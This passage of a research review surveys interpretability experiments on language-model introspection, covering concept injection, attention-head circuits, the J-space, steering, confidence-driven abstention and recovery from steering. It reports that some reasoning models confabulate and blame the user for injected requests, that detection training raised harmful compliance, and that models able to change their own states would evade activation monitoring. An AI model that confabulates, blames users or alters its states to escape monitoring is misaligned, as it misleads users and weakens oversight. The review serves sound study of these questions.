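*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* relied on transcoders, which only approximate the model, and on a second model to grade the replies. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoided both by studying the models' own attention heads and using a task that needs no grader. The prompt lists ten labelled words. The experimenters inject a concept at one of them or at none, and the model has to answer with that word's label or with "none". They read the answer from the logits at the first token of the reply, before the model has written anything.

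Qwen3-4B found the right position on 54.5% of injected trials, Llama-3.1-8B on 44.3% and Gemma-3-12B on 66.0%, averaged over six ways of labelling the words. Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%. Without an injection, the models correctly answered "none" on 89.4%, 62.8% and 87.8% of trials, respectively. The researchers chose the 300 words from each model's vocabulary whose vectors that model located best, so these rates do not describe typical concepts.

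To find the responsible heads, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the same prompt with and without an injection and copied the outputs of chosen heads from one run into the other. In each model, 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, largely control whether the model reports a position at all. These are different components from the gate features in the MLPs. Copying the gate heads' outputs from an injected run into a clean one raised Gemma's rate of reporting some position from 12.2% to 62.6%. One or two router heads in a later layer help determine which position the model reports.

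The researchers then changed both groups of heads on trials with an injection and counted how often the model answered "none".

| Change to an injected trial | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Router heads reset to their values without an injection | 49.3% | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| Gate heads reset, router heads supplied with a position | 76.3% | 53.9% | 73.7% |
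| Both reset | 83.4% | 61.4% | 79.4% |

Resetting the gate heads made the models answer "none" much more often, even when the router heads had information about a position. In another test, the gate heads' outputs came from an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs came from an injection at a different word. The models named the router heads' word on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word on 3% to 5%.

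Zou and colleagues take this as indirect evidence of metacognitive representation, the hardest of Lindsey's criteria to establish. Supplying the position was not enough to produce a report, as it should have been if the models translated a disturbance directly into a position label. Another part of the model controls whether the position gets reported. This is better evidence than a correct answer because it shows that the models use the result of a detection in further computation.

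However, the same division could occur in a task about the text. A model asked to find the misspelled word in a list, or to answer "none" if there isn't one, also has to determine whether there is an error and where it is. Separate heads for these two steps would not show that the model represents the misspelling as one of its own internal states. The circuit for reporting injections is evidence of an intermediate step, which a sceptic can accept.

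The two studies emphasise different components partly because their tasks differ. When the injection is at an earlier word, information about it has to reach the end of the prompt, and only attention can carry it there. Gated tasks resemble the task with ten words in that the injection stops before the answer, so the search for a detection signal in Gemma-4-31B should probably begin with its attention heads.

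Zou and colleagues also injected random directions of the same length as the concept vectors. The models located these on 0.8%, 6.7% and 0% of trials, and reported a position no more often than when nothing was injected. The researchers conclude that the mechanism responds to the content of the injection, not just its presence. The comparison favors the concept vectors, because the researchers chose the concepts for being easy to locate but did not select the random directions.

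Their comparison of easy concepts with hard ones may be more useful for understanding the gated tasks. Injections of easy concepts changed the tokens' keys by only 1.08 to 1.22 times as much as injections of hard ones, but the gate heads' queries picked up those changes 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. So whether a model reports an injection depends partly on the size of the change and partly on how well its heads pick it up. Gemma-4-31B's trouble with fear and disgust could have the same cause. The vectors for those emotions may disturb the model as much as the vector for anger does, but in directions that the relevant heads pick up poorly.

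### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

Neither circuit explains how a model could connect a particular concept to an arbitrary instruction. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) offer a possible answer in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Working mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they looked for internal representations that the model is ready to put into words, and found that it also uses them to reason without writing anything down.

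At its last step, a language model multiplies the final layer's vector by a fixed matrix W, which gives a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies W to the activations of an earlier layer, but often gives unreadable results there because different layers store information in different directions. The Jacobian lens corrects for this. Let h(t) be the residual stream at some layer and token t, and let h_final(t′) be the final layer's vector at the same token or a later one. Then

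J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Each entry of the matrix J gives the average effect of a small change in one number of h(t) on one number of h_final(t′). Gurnee and colleagues took the average over many positions in a thousand prompts. This matters because a pattern can make a model say "spider" in one particular sentence for reasons that have little to do with spiders. Averaging keeps only what the pattern tends to do across contexts. The readout for an activation h is

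lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where norm rescales the vector and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The highest-ranked tokens are the words that h generally disposes the model to say, now or later.

The lens also gives each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. An activation belongs to the J-space if it is a sum of positive amounts of only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. For any other activation, the nearest such sum is called its J-space part. This part is small, and the J-lens vectors account for at most about 10% of the variation in the model's activations beyond what random vectors would. The J-space part carries meaningful content from about a third of the way through the model until just before the last few layers.

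The J-space part of a concept vector is small, but it matters most for reports. The researchers made concept vectors with Lindsey's method and split each into its J-space part, which carried only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, and the remainder. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another item. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials when they used only the J-space parts, but on only 5% when they used the remainders, scaled to the same size. In a version of the injected-thought experiment, the J-space part again produced most of the correct names. The effect of an injected anger vector on a gated task may therefore come from its small J-space part. The SPAR team could test this by injecting the two parts separately.

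### Passing one content to many operations

To test whether the model reasons with these representations, the researchers exchange one for another in the middle of a computation. Suppose an activation h contains an amount a of the J-lens vector for "spider" and an amount b of the one for "ant". They replace h with

h′ = h + (b − a) · v_spider + (a − b) · v_ant

which swaps the two amounts and leaves everything else in h as it was.

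When the model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unstated middle step, swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

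The vector for "ant" might also partly encode "6". To check, the researchers compared swaps of the middle step with swaps of the answer itself at different depths. Swaps of the middle step took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model works out the animal first and then uses it to find the number of legs.

Another experiment tested whether different operations can use the same representation. The prompts asked for facts about France, such as its capital, main language and continent. In each prompt, the researchers swapped the representation of France for that of China, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category. The swap produced the right new answer on 76 of 192 trials, and on 101 when they doubled its strength. Most failures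 occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, which the model may handle elsewhere or represent in a way that the lens misses.

The model can use some information without involving the J-space. Models keep track of how many characters a line contains, which helps them break text at a regular width. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was only continuing such a text, the count did not appear in the J-space, and swapping the numbers there didn't change where the lines broke. When the researchers asked for the count, it appeared there. They also asked for the first letter of the count, which required the model to use the number without stating it. In one passage the model answered "F", for a number in the forties. Replacing the forties with the sixties in the J-space changed the answer to "S".

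This is close to what a gated task requires. Asking for the first letter of a number is an arbitrary operation, like the SPAR team's rule tying anger to doubling. If injected anger enters the J-space, later layers can use it to choose an amendment or to decide whether to double a sum. That would explain how Gemma-4-31B could follow the amendment instruction without any examples. This explanation extrapolates from Claude to Gemma, but Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, has replicated some of the J-space results in an open-weight model. His replication appears in Anthropic's collection of invited responses, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

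The same experiments also show why flexible use is not enough to make a computation higher-order. "Spider" is about an animal in a question and "France" is about a country, and the model can pass either to whatever operation comes next without representing that it has a thought about spiders or France. Anger in the J-space could be about the user, the message or the model itself, and the model could use it equally well in each case to double a sum.

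In another experiment, the prompt stated the condition. The researchers showed a model a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. The model then had to decide whether to repeat its choice or switch. The lens showed words like "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one, and swapping these representations reversed the choice. So a model can form an internal signal for the result of a conditional, and then act on it, even when the condition is written in the prompt. Refuting the sceptic would therefore require finding a signal in Gemma-4-31B that anger is active in the model, not just a signal for "double".

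### Availability without self-monitoring

The comparison of the J-space to a workspace comes from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness developed by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, among others. According to the theory, most processing in the brain is unconscious, and information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache hold that a conscious machine would need both global availability, the ability to select information and use it flexibly, and self-monitoring, the ability to gather information about itself and include it in its reasoning.

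*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a response to the J-space paper, concludes that the model meets the condition of global availability. It is more cautious about self-monitoring, finding only "preliminary signatures", such as J-space contents that seem to comment on the model's own honesty. It highlights the finding that the base model already has a workspace, while signs of self-monitoring appear only after the model has been trained as an assistant. Reports of injected thoughts become reliable in the same period of training, though nobody has shown that the two changes have a common cause.

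Dehaene and Naccache also see differences between the model and the human brain. Activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself through loops, whereas information in a transformer passes through the layers once for each token. The J-space also seems to hold more at once than human working memory, although many of its roughly 25 active words may describe the same idea. These differences matter more to whether Claude is conscious than to whether a model can act on its own states. Their assessment is useful for gated tasks because it separates availability from self-monitoring. The swap experiments are strong evidence of availability, but the SPAR team's conclusion needs evidence of self-monitoring.

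### When an edit changes what a model computes from

Every experiment with injected concepts also assumes that the injection creates a state like one the model would reach by itself. The added vector might instead only push later layers towards some answer. To tell these cases apart, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) propose in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* that an edit changes a model's computational state only if a later computation uses the edited value according to its meaning.

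They first built a case that meets the criterion. They trained a model with 7 billion weights to follow a series of moves through eight possible states and to write down the state after each move. Part of each state depends on the order of the moves. The researchers changed the internal representation of this part at the token where the model had written it, but left the written token alone. If s is the original state, s* the edited one and m the next move, then

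a real change of state gives m(s*), while an ineffective edit gives m(s)

The model continued from the edited state on 80% of test items under one set of move rules and 91% under another. Equally complex edits in random directions had this effect on about 2% of items. When the next move was changed and the edit kept the same, the result changed correctly, so the edit had not just inserted a particular answer.

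Ordinary steering did much worse. The researchers made a steering vector from the outputs of attention heads while a model performed a task, such as translating English words into Spanish from correct examples. They then added the vector at one layer while the model processed a prompt with scrambled examples. For reference, they measured the improvement from copying the correct prompt's activations into every remaining layer. The vector produced 54% of that improvement in a Qwen model and 82% in a Llama model. But it was 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times in Llama, as the typical difference between activations for the correct and scrambled prompts. When they shrank it to that typical length, it had almost no effect. Copying the correct prompt's activation into that layer alone also had almost no effect.

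A steering vector can make a model produce the right answer without recreating the activation that normally produces it. In this part of their work, Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer per model, which they chose because steering was effective there. Their figures don't show how unnatural an anger injection is. The SPAR team measured injection strength relative to the point at which a model can no longer do arithmetic. This keeps the model working but doesn't show how the injection compares with the effect of reading angry text.

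The swap from France to China satisfies the criterion well, because the model answers each question with what is true of China. The gated tasks satisfy part of it. In Gemma-4-31B, the same anger vector makes the model double the sum in one task and give the next amendment in the other, and it mostly has neither effect when the target is another emotion. Later computation uses the vector as a representation of anger. But these tasks can't distinguish "the message is angry" from "anger is active in me", so researchers need a situation where the two have different consequences.

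### Proposed tests of a gated task

The tests in this part are only proposals. All could use Gemma-4-31B with anger as the target, the case with the strongest behavioural evidence. Researchers would first use activation patching to look for a detection signal. They would run the same sum with and without injected anger, then copy the outputs of small groups of attention heads from one run to the other until the answer changes. They would also have to check that the copied outputs do not simply contain the anger pattern, since copying that pattern would only repeat the injection.

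| Proposed test | If the model represents its own state | If injected anger passes for input | If the model uses a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the signal alone into a trial without anger | The sum doubles, and the model attributes anger to itself when asked | The sum doubles, and the model attributes anger to the user when asked | The sum may double, but answers about anger don't change |
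| Remove the signal and keep the anger pattern | Doubling for injected anger stops, but the model can still double for an angry message | Doubling stops in both cases | Doubling stops only if the researchers remove the threshold's result |
| Remove the same signal in a new task | The new task fails too | The new task fails too | The new task may still work |
| Set injected anger against anger in the text | The model can respond to one and ignore the other | The model confuses the two | The larger or better-matched pattern determines the answer |

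Copying the signal from a doubling trial into an amendment trial would be more informative than copying it into another doubling trial, which would not prove much because the signal might just mean "double". In an amendment trial, an instruction to double should have no effect, but a signal that the target is present should make the model move on to the next amendment. Copying the signal into a conversation with joy as the target would then distinguish "anger is present" from "the target is present". Zou and colleagues made a similar comparison when they took the outputs of gate heads and router heads from injections at different words.

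Suppose the transplanted signal represents anger. The researchers could ask whether the user seems angry and, in a separate run, whether the model detects anger in its own processing. A sceptic would expect the transplant to affect the answer about the user. The SPAR team's interpretation predicts a larger effect on the answer about the model. Neither answer would be reliable alone, because models can be strongly inclined to deny having internal states. The researchers should therefore compare how much the transplant changes the logits, and include unrelated questions whose answer is normally "no".

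Removing the signal is the most direct test of the own-state explanation, but only if the anger pattern remains. Researchers could check that with a probe and by measuring whether angry words are still more likely. They would also need a control in which the model is told to double the sum whenever the user sounds angry. If removing the signal stopped the model from following this instruction too, the signal would be part of how the model normally recognizes angry messages. If the model still responded to angry messages but no longer to injected anger, the sceptic would have to explain why following a rule about the input depends on a part of the model that ordinary input doesn't need.

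The new task should differ from both existing ones and include no examples. For instance, the model could be told to answer in French if it senses anger. If the signal found in the doubling task were also necessary here, the model would be using one detection for several purposes, which would count against a narrow mechanism set up for each conversation. This result would still not show whether the signal represents the model's own state or a belief about the message.

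To distinguish the effects of injected anger from those of anger in the text, researchers would need trials with neither, with each alone, and with both. Some trials could also combine an angry message with injected joy. The model would have to double the sum only when researchers had injected anger.

A difference in size could confound this comparison, because a second threshold could pick out an injection much larger than the change that angry text causes. Shih and colleagues scaled their steering vectors to the size of a natural change. The same could be done here by measuring how far a furious message moves the activations along the anger direction, then injecting anger at that strength over the same tokens. An injection that weak might have no effect, which would suggest that the original results depended on an unnaturally strong disturbance. If Gemma-4-31B still told the two kinds of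 anger apart at matched strength, it would be hard to argue that it had mistaken the injection for part of the message.

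## Whether models act on their states without being told to

In a gated task, experimenters plant a state in the model and tell it which state to look for and what to do on finding it. In ordinary use, nobody plants a state or gives such instructions. Confidence is useful for studying self-monitoring without these, because a model's certainty varies naturally from question to question and can show in its behaviour, for example when an unsure model declines to answer or leaves the question to somebody else.

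### Leaving a question to a teammate

Ackerman (2025) built two games on this idea in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*. He didn't ask the models how confident they were, because their training data contains a great deal of human introspection, which they can imitate.

In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a hard question or passes it to a teammate. The aim is for the team to get as many questions right as possible, and the prompt shows how the teammate did on earlier questions. Ackerman had already tested each model alone on the same questions, so he knew which ones it tended to get wrong. A model that uses its own uncertainty should delegate those questions.

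A model might also delegate questions because they look hard, which anyone reading the text could see. Ackerman therefore calculated the partial correlation between delegating a question and having failed it, which measures how closely the two vary together once the influence of other factors is removed. Those factors were the question's subject, its length, any human ratings of its difficulty and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many of the 17 models were still more likely to delegate questions they had failed, but the partial correlation never exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be perfect.

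The correctness of an earlier answer is a crude measure of certainty, since a model can be confident in a wrong answer. For models whose token probabilities are available, Ackerman also used the entropy of the earlier answer, which is low when one option has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread over several. Entropy predicted delegation better than correctness did, with a partial correlation of almost 0.5 for the best model.

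The models gained little from this. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 made its team more accurate than the better member would have been alone, by 5.4 percentage points on a set of science questions and 8.6 points on a set of factual questions. Others relied on misleading cues. For example, several delegated a larger share of the questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that such monitoring has limited value and generally doesn't lead to reliable changes of strategy.

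In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and asked for a different one, without showing it the earlier answer. To do well, the model had to work out what it would have answered and avoid it. As a control, he told the model only that its earlier reply had been lost. After allowing for changes in the control, even the best models changed their answers about half as often as they should have. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) did better than the control on both sets of questions in a way that Ackerman could not explain by random guessing, choosing implausible options or adding noise.

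A first-order signal could produce success in either game. If the evidence for every answer is weak, "delegate" may be the strongest option, much as, on Carruthers's account, a weak memory could make a monkey decline a test. Ackerman found that models could also succeed when they had to write only whether they would answer or delegate, not the answer itself. This rules out direct competition between the answers and the word for delegating, but weak evidence could still cause a model to delegate. In the Second Chance Game, a model could suppress whichever answer is currently strongest without representing it as the answer it would have given.

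### Whether confidence causes abstention

Ackerman measured correlations, so some other property of the questions might explain both the uncertainty and the delegation. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tried to change the confidence itself. They first gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though every question had one, and told the model to choose the fifth option if none of the others was clearly correct. So the instruction described a condition of the question and left the model to respond to its own uncertainty.

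The researchers took a model's confidence from the first round, before abstaining was possible. They used the probability of the option it chose, rescaled so that it matched the model's actual accuracy as closely as possible. They then fitted

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ · confidence + β₂ · difficulty)

where σ turns any number into a probability, and difficulty is measured by how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over 20 runs with the options shuffled. In the second round, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions. An increase of 0.1 in confidence made it about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. Difficulty added little once the formula included confidence.

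The causal test used steering on Gemma 3 27B. The steering vector was the model's average activations on 25 questions where the best answer was far more probable than abstaining, minus its average activations on 25 questions where the margin was small. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly. Without steering, it abstained 28.2% of the time. At the strongest settings, subtracting the vector in the middle layers raised this rate to 66.5%, and adding it lowered the rate to 7.0%.

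Steering could have changed how confident the model was or how much confidence it required before answering. A statistical analysis attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the answers and 26.2% to a change in the confidence required.

But this analysis is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. Gemma chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the fifth option was more probable than the most probable answer. The researchers built the steering vector from the margin between those two options, and they measured changes in confidence by changes in the same margin. A vector that only made the model more willing to pick an answer would give similar results. The effect was strongest at layer 31 of 62, which suggests that the vector changed something more general than a preference for writing one digit over another, but not necessarily a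 representation of confidence.

In the last round, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated percentage, so the correct action depended on a state that nobody had planted. GPT-4o's confidence from the first round influenced its decisions about as much as the stated threshold did. But GPT-4o was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma 3 27B hardly responded to the original wording, and the researchers tried 20 paraphrases to find one that worked well.

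### What a confidence rating measures

Kumaran and colleagues also considered whether a first-order signal, the probability a model assigns to its answer, is enough to explain when it abstains. This probability comes from the same computation that selects the answer, so it may reflect only the strength of the evidence for each option. They therefore showed each model its own answer in a separate run and asked how likely that answer was to be right. These ratings were worse than the probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but they improved the prediction of abstention in all four models even after controlling for the probabilities.

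The researchers suggest that a second-order signal, which evaluates the answer, may contribute to abstention along with the first-order signal. They say the pattern is consistent with this but doesn't establish it.

A later study makes this interpretation less likely. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence. Only afterwards did he ask them to choose between showing that answer to a user and saying "I don't know". He compared how well the rating predicted this choice with how well it predicted whether the answer was right:

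gap = AUROC(shown or withheld) − AUROC(right or wrong)

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen answer of the first kind received a higher rating than one of the second kind, so guessing gives 0.5. Across eight combinations of model and question set, the median gap was 0.13 for verbal confidence ratings and 0.02 for confidence calculated from token probabilities. Kumaran then removed whatever the verbal ratings shared with the probabilities. What remained still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but barely predicted whether the answer was right. He concludes that a verbal rating mainly reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer.

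Some of the evidence comes from Gemma-4-31B, the model that did best on the gated tasks. Its activations just after it gave an answer predicted whether it would later withhold that answer, even though it had not yet been told about the choice. Steering it along a direction specific to verbal confidence changed how often it withheld answers. A state that arises naturally in this model therefore seems to affect both what it says about its confidence and what it does later, without an instruction connecting the two.

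But readiness to commit to an answer is a disposition, and a disposition can affect a model's behaviour without the model representing that it has one. People who feel inclined to stand by an answer can do so without thinking about the inclination. If the extra information in the ratings is about readiness rather than correctness, it is weak evidence that the models evaluate their answers.

### Competing beliefs

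Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues made the broader claim that models form beliefs, act on them and monitor them. To measure how dominant a belief was, they copied activations from the model's reasoning into a separate prompt, in place of the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue. If it went on to talk about Paris, for example, they counted the copied activation as containing "Paris". The more activations contained an answer, the more dominant they took that belief to be.

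Dominance varied sensibly with the prompt. A false claim became more dominant when the prompt attributed it to an encyclopaedia rather than an anonymous Reddit post. Telling the models that their memory for facts was unreliable slightly weakened the correct belief, even when the prompt suggested no other answer.

For the causal test, the researchers took an activation containing the answer the model had rejected and added it at intervals while the model reasoned, stopping before the final answer. Success rates ranged from 66.7% to 85.4%. A trial counted as a success if the relative logits of the two answers moved in the intended direction, even if the answer didn't change, so chance is 50%. The result shows that what a model represents while reasoning affects its conclusion, as any first-order account would predict.

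The claim about monitoring needs more evidence than this. When Gemma-3 27B labeled the strength of its own beliefs as low, middle or high, injecting the false belief raised the share of "high" labels for that belief from 17% to 47% on factual questions. The text was unchanged, so the labels depended on the activations. In Llama, the same intervention had no effect on a task about what a pronoun refers to. But no experiment showed that the models used this information to revise a belief, which the indicator under test requires. The researchers say it is unclear how models use monitoring to update beliefs.

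### Recovery from steering

A model that monitored its own processing might respond to a disturbance without being asked. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) looked for this by steering models towards irrelevant topics throughout their replies to simple questions. They took the steering directions from sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features.

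In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while the researchers amplified a feature for positions of the human body. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave a reasonable explanation of probability. The second attempt still included a stray reference to Snell's law, which comes from optics.

Such recoveries are rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered replies and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, recovered less than 1% of the time. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 replies. These figures count only explicit restarts, so they exclude replies that drift back to the question without comment. Recovery, like the detection of injected thoughts, happens only within a narrow range of steering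 strengths.

The model may have detected the disturbance itself, or only the off-topic text it had written. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues copied the beginnings of steered replies that had recovered, and had the same model continue them without steering. The unsteered model restarted 7.0% to 13.5% of the time, while the steered model restarted 2% to 3% of the time in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered restarts led to a better answer, compared with about half of the steered ones. Reading off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and steering seems to make one less likely. A restart caused this way fails Lindsey's internality criterion, because any reader of the reply could have noticed the same problem.

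Staying on topic after the restart is harder to explain, since the steering is still active. One possibility is that the model continues in the same way because its most recent sentences are on topic. The researchers tested this with 447 replies that had recovered. They scored text written under steering for relevance in three conditions:

| What came before the scored text | Mean relevance |
|---|---|
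| Nothing | 8.7 |
| On-topic text of the same length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

On-topic text explains about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wording of the restart may be especially helpful, or that restarting engages other internal mechanisms. Selection may also contribute, because the 447 replies were included for having improved after the restart, while the continuations in the other two conditions were not selected for quality.

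The researchers also looked for features involved in recovery and found 26 that responded differently when a reply matched its question than when it belonged to another question. Setting all 26 to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of replies and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Disabling random features with similar activity caused no reduction, so the 26 features contribute to recovery. However, some are more active in on-topic text and others in off-topic text, and the researchers do not claim to have found a monitoring circuit. A feature could also compare a reply with its question by processing only the text.

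Llama-3.3-70B restarted much more often, in 31.7% of replies, when the prompt told it to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. Fine-tuning a smaller Llama model on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

### Detecting steering without resisting it

Llama-3.3-70B may resist steering to some extent without detecting it, and models can also detect steering without resisting it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) extended the earlier work on training a small model to report injected thoughts. They fine-tuned seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections and named the concept in 71.2% of cases. None of the seven models reported an injection when nothing had been injected.

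They then tested whether this helped the models withstand steering. For each of 150 factual questions, they made a vector that pushed towards a particular wrong answer, and counted how often each of five of the models gave that answer before and after the training.

| Model | Injections detected after training | Steered to the wrong answer before training | Steered to the wrong answer after training |
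|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

All five models became easier to steer after they were trained to detect injections. But the training also did other damage, so this doesn't show that detecting an injection makes a model more vulnerable to it. Gemma 2 9B's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after the training, compared with 1% before. Incoherence also made the untrained models seem harder to steer. At the highest strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B's replies made no sense, and a nonsensical reply doesn't count as the targeted wrong answer. Comparing these models with ones fine-tuned equally heavily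 on something else would show how much of the change comes from learning to detect injections.

The results show that a model can report most injections accurately and still do what they push it to do. Fonseca Rivera and Africa think that the model detects injections and produces answers through different pathways. In Gemma 2 9B, the disturbances caused by different concepts gradually turn towards a common direction over the layers after the injection, and this direction makes the model report an injection. The alignment is strongest at the final layer, after the layers that work out the answer have already used the injected content, and information in a transformer can't move back down to them.

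The detector also seems simple. It worked on vectors made by other methods if they pointed in roughly the same direction as those used in training, but almost never if they didn't, as a fixed threshold would. The models learned to recognise a set of similar directions and report them, but nothing in their training rewarded them for using the detection to protect an answer.

### Words a model did not choose

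Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into models' replies and then asked whether they had meant to say it. He did not tell them to examine their earlier states. The models accepted the word as intended more often if he had injected the matching concept into their activations beforehand, and they sometimes made up a reason for having used it.

The text is the same with and without the injection, so the change must come from the activations. Lindsey takes this as evidence that the model compares the word with its earlier internal states to judge whether it intended the word. The question doesn't mention activations, so the model would be using its internal states without being told to.

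A first-order explanation is also possible. Injecting "bread" may make the earlier conversation seem to have been about bread, so the word no longer looks out of place. A person who read the transcript with that mistaken impression would also conclude that the word was deliberate. Researchers could test this by asking the model, in separate runs, whether it meant to say the word and whether the word fits the conversation. If the injection changed only the first answer, the model would probably be drawing on something like an intention, whereas the first-order explanation would be enough if both answers changed.

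### Requests that nobody made

An injection can change what a model takes the conversation to have been about. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) asked six reasoning models (models trained to write out a chain of thought before answering) for a haiku on one topic while injecting another. Ou recorded a model's activations at the end of a prompt asking for a haiku about, say, a quark, removed the part of those activations that such prompts share, and added the rest to the model's activations on a prompt asking for a haiku about a cellphone. Ou applied the injection only at the end of the prompt, not while the model wrote.

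The models behaved as if the user had asked about quarks. When Ou told them to repeat the request word for word, they gave the injected topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. In the four models whose haiku could be scored reliably, 99% of the poems were about the injected topic. When the models were not given a warning, their reasoning never mentioned the topic the user had actually asked about.

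Warnings hardly helped. Ou added sentences to the prompt that said something was off, told the model to reread the request, or stated the real topic. Whatever the warning, the models wrote about the real topic alone in only 3% to 4% of cases. They covered both topics more often, in up to 13% of cases. In 29% of the warned chains of thought from one of the smaller models, the model blamed the user for the discrepancy, typically by supposing that the user had been confused or had changed their mind. In the other 71%, it kept to the injected topic without blaming the user.

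The models treat the injected topic as what the user asked for, which seems to strongly support the sceptic's view that a planted state passes for part of the input. But the injection is harder to correct than text. When Ou wrote the false request in the prompt instead of injecting it, the same kind of warning corrected the model. In another version, Ou injected the topic only over the instruction to repeat the request, leaving the request itself and a warning that named the real topic untouched. One model still gave the injected topic for seven of the eight pairs.

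Ou offers a way to reconcile this with Lindsey's finding that models can notice an injected thought. Lindsey added a concept to a context that the model still represented correctly, so the model had something to compare the concept with. Ou's injection changed the model's representation of the request itself, so a model checking for oddities against that representation would find none. The difference in models could matter just as much, since Lindsey used much more capable models than Ou, who worked with open models of 7 to 32 billion weights. Ou also found only a weak effect in a model without training in reasoning.

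The sample is small, with only about 32 independent cases for each warning, because repeated replies to the same prompt were nearly identical. Ou also tried an ordinary steering vector, but it either left the topic unchanged or had to be so strong that the text became repetitive. The finding therefore applies to activations copied from a model that is about to carry out a different request, and may not extend to concept vectors like those in the gated tasks.

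### Signs of conflict that may do nothing

Some of the models' internal activity did respond to the mismatch. In two of the models, Ou measured attention to the requested topic, which the prompt stated in clean text. The models attended to it two to three times as strongly with an injection as without one. This looked like a reaction to the conflict, and could be mistaken for double-checking the request, but the output with an injection did not depend on it. When Ou blocked attention to the requested topic, the models wrote about the injected topic just as before. Without an injection, the same block made them lose the requested topic altogether.

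The same caution applies to the traces of self-monitoring in the J-space. The Jacobian lens sometimes shows words such as "BUT" and "damn" that read like comments on what the model is doing but don't appear in its output. The model is disposed to say these words, but they may not be evaluations of its own processing. "BUT", for example, could anticipate a contrast in the next sentence.

This also does not show that the model uses the word. The swaps by Gurnee and colleagues showed that kind of dependence for "spider" and "France", but not for "BUT" or "damn". To show that a model acts on one of these signals, researchers would have to suppress the signal where the model would otherwise correct itself, leave the mistake in place, and check whether the model still corrects it. The closest existing test removed 26 features from Llama-3.3-70B, and three-quarters of the restarts still occurred.

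## Whether models can change their own states on request

A model that identified one of its states might change that state as well as its output, as a person might calm down on noticing that they are angry. This would make the model harder to monitor through its activations. Lindsey points out that every model controls its activations in a trivial sense, because its weights determine them, but researchers want to know whether a model can move a particular state in a requested direction.

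One way to find out comes from neuroscience. In a typical neurofeedback experiment, a person looks at pictures of spiders while a computer converts their brain activity into a fear score and shows it to them. They try to lower the score by any mental strategy they like, such as imagining lovely spiders. For a language model, researchers compute the score from activations and show it to the model as text. If h₁ to h_L are the activations at some layer on the L tokens of a sentence, and v is the direction that the researchers have chosen, a simple score is

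score = v · (h₁ + … + h_L) / L

The model then has to move this number up or down.

### Learning from labelled sentences

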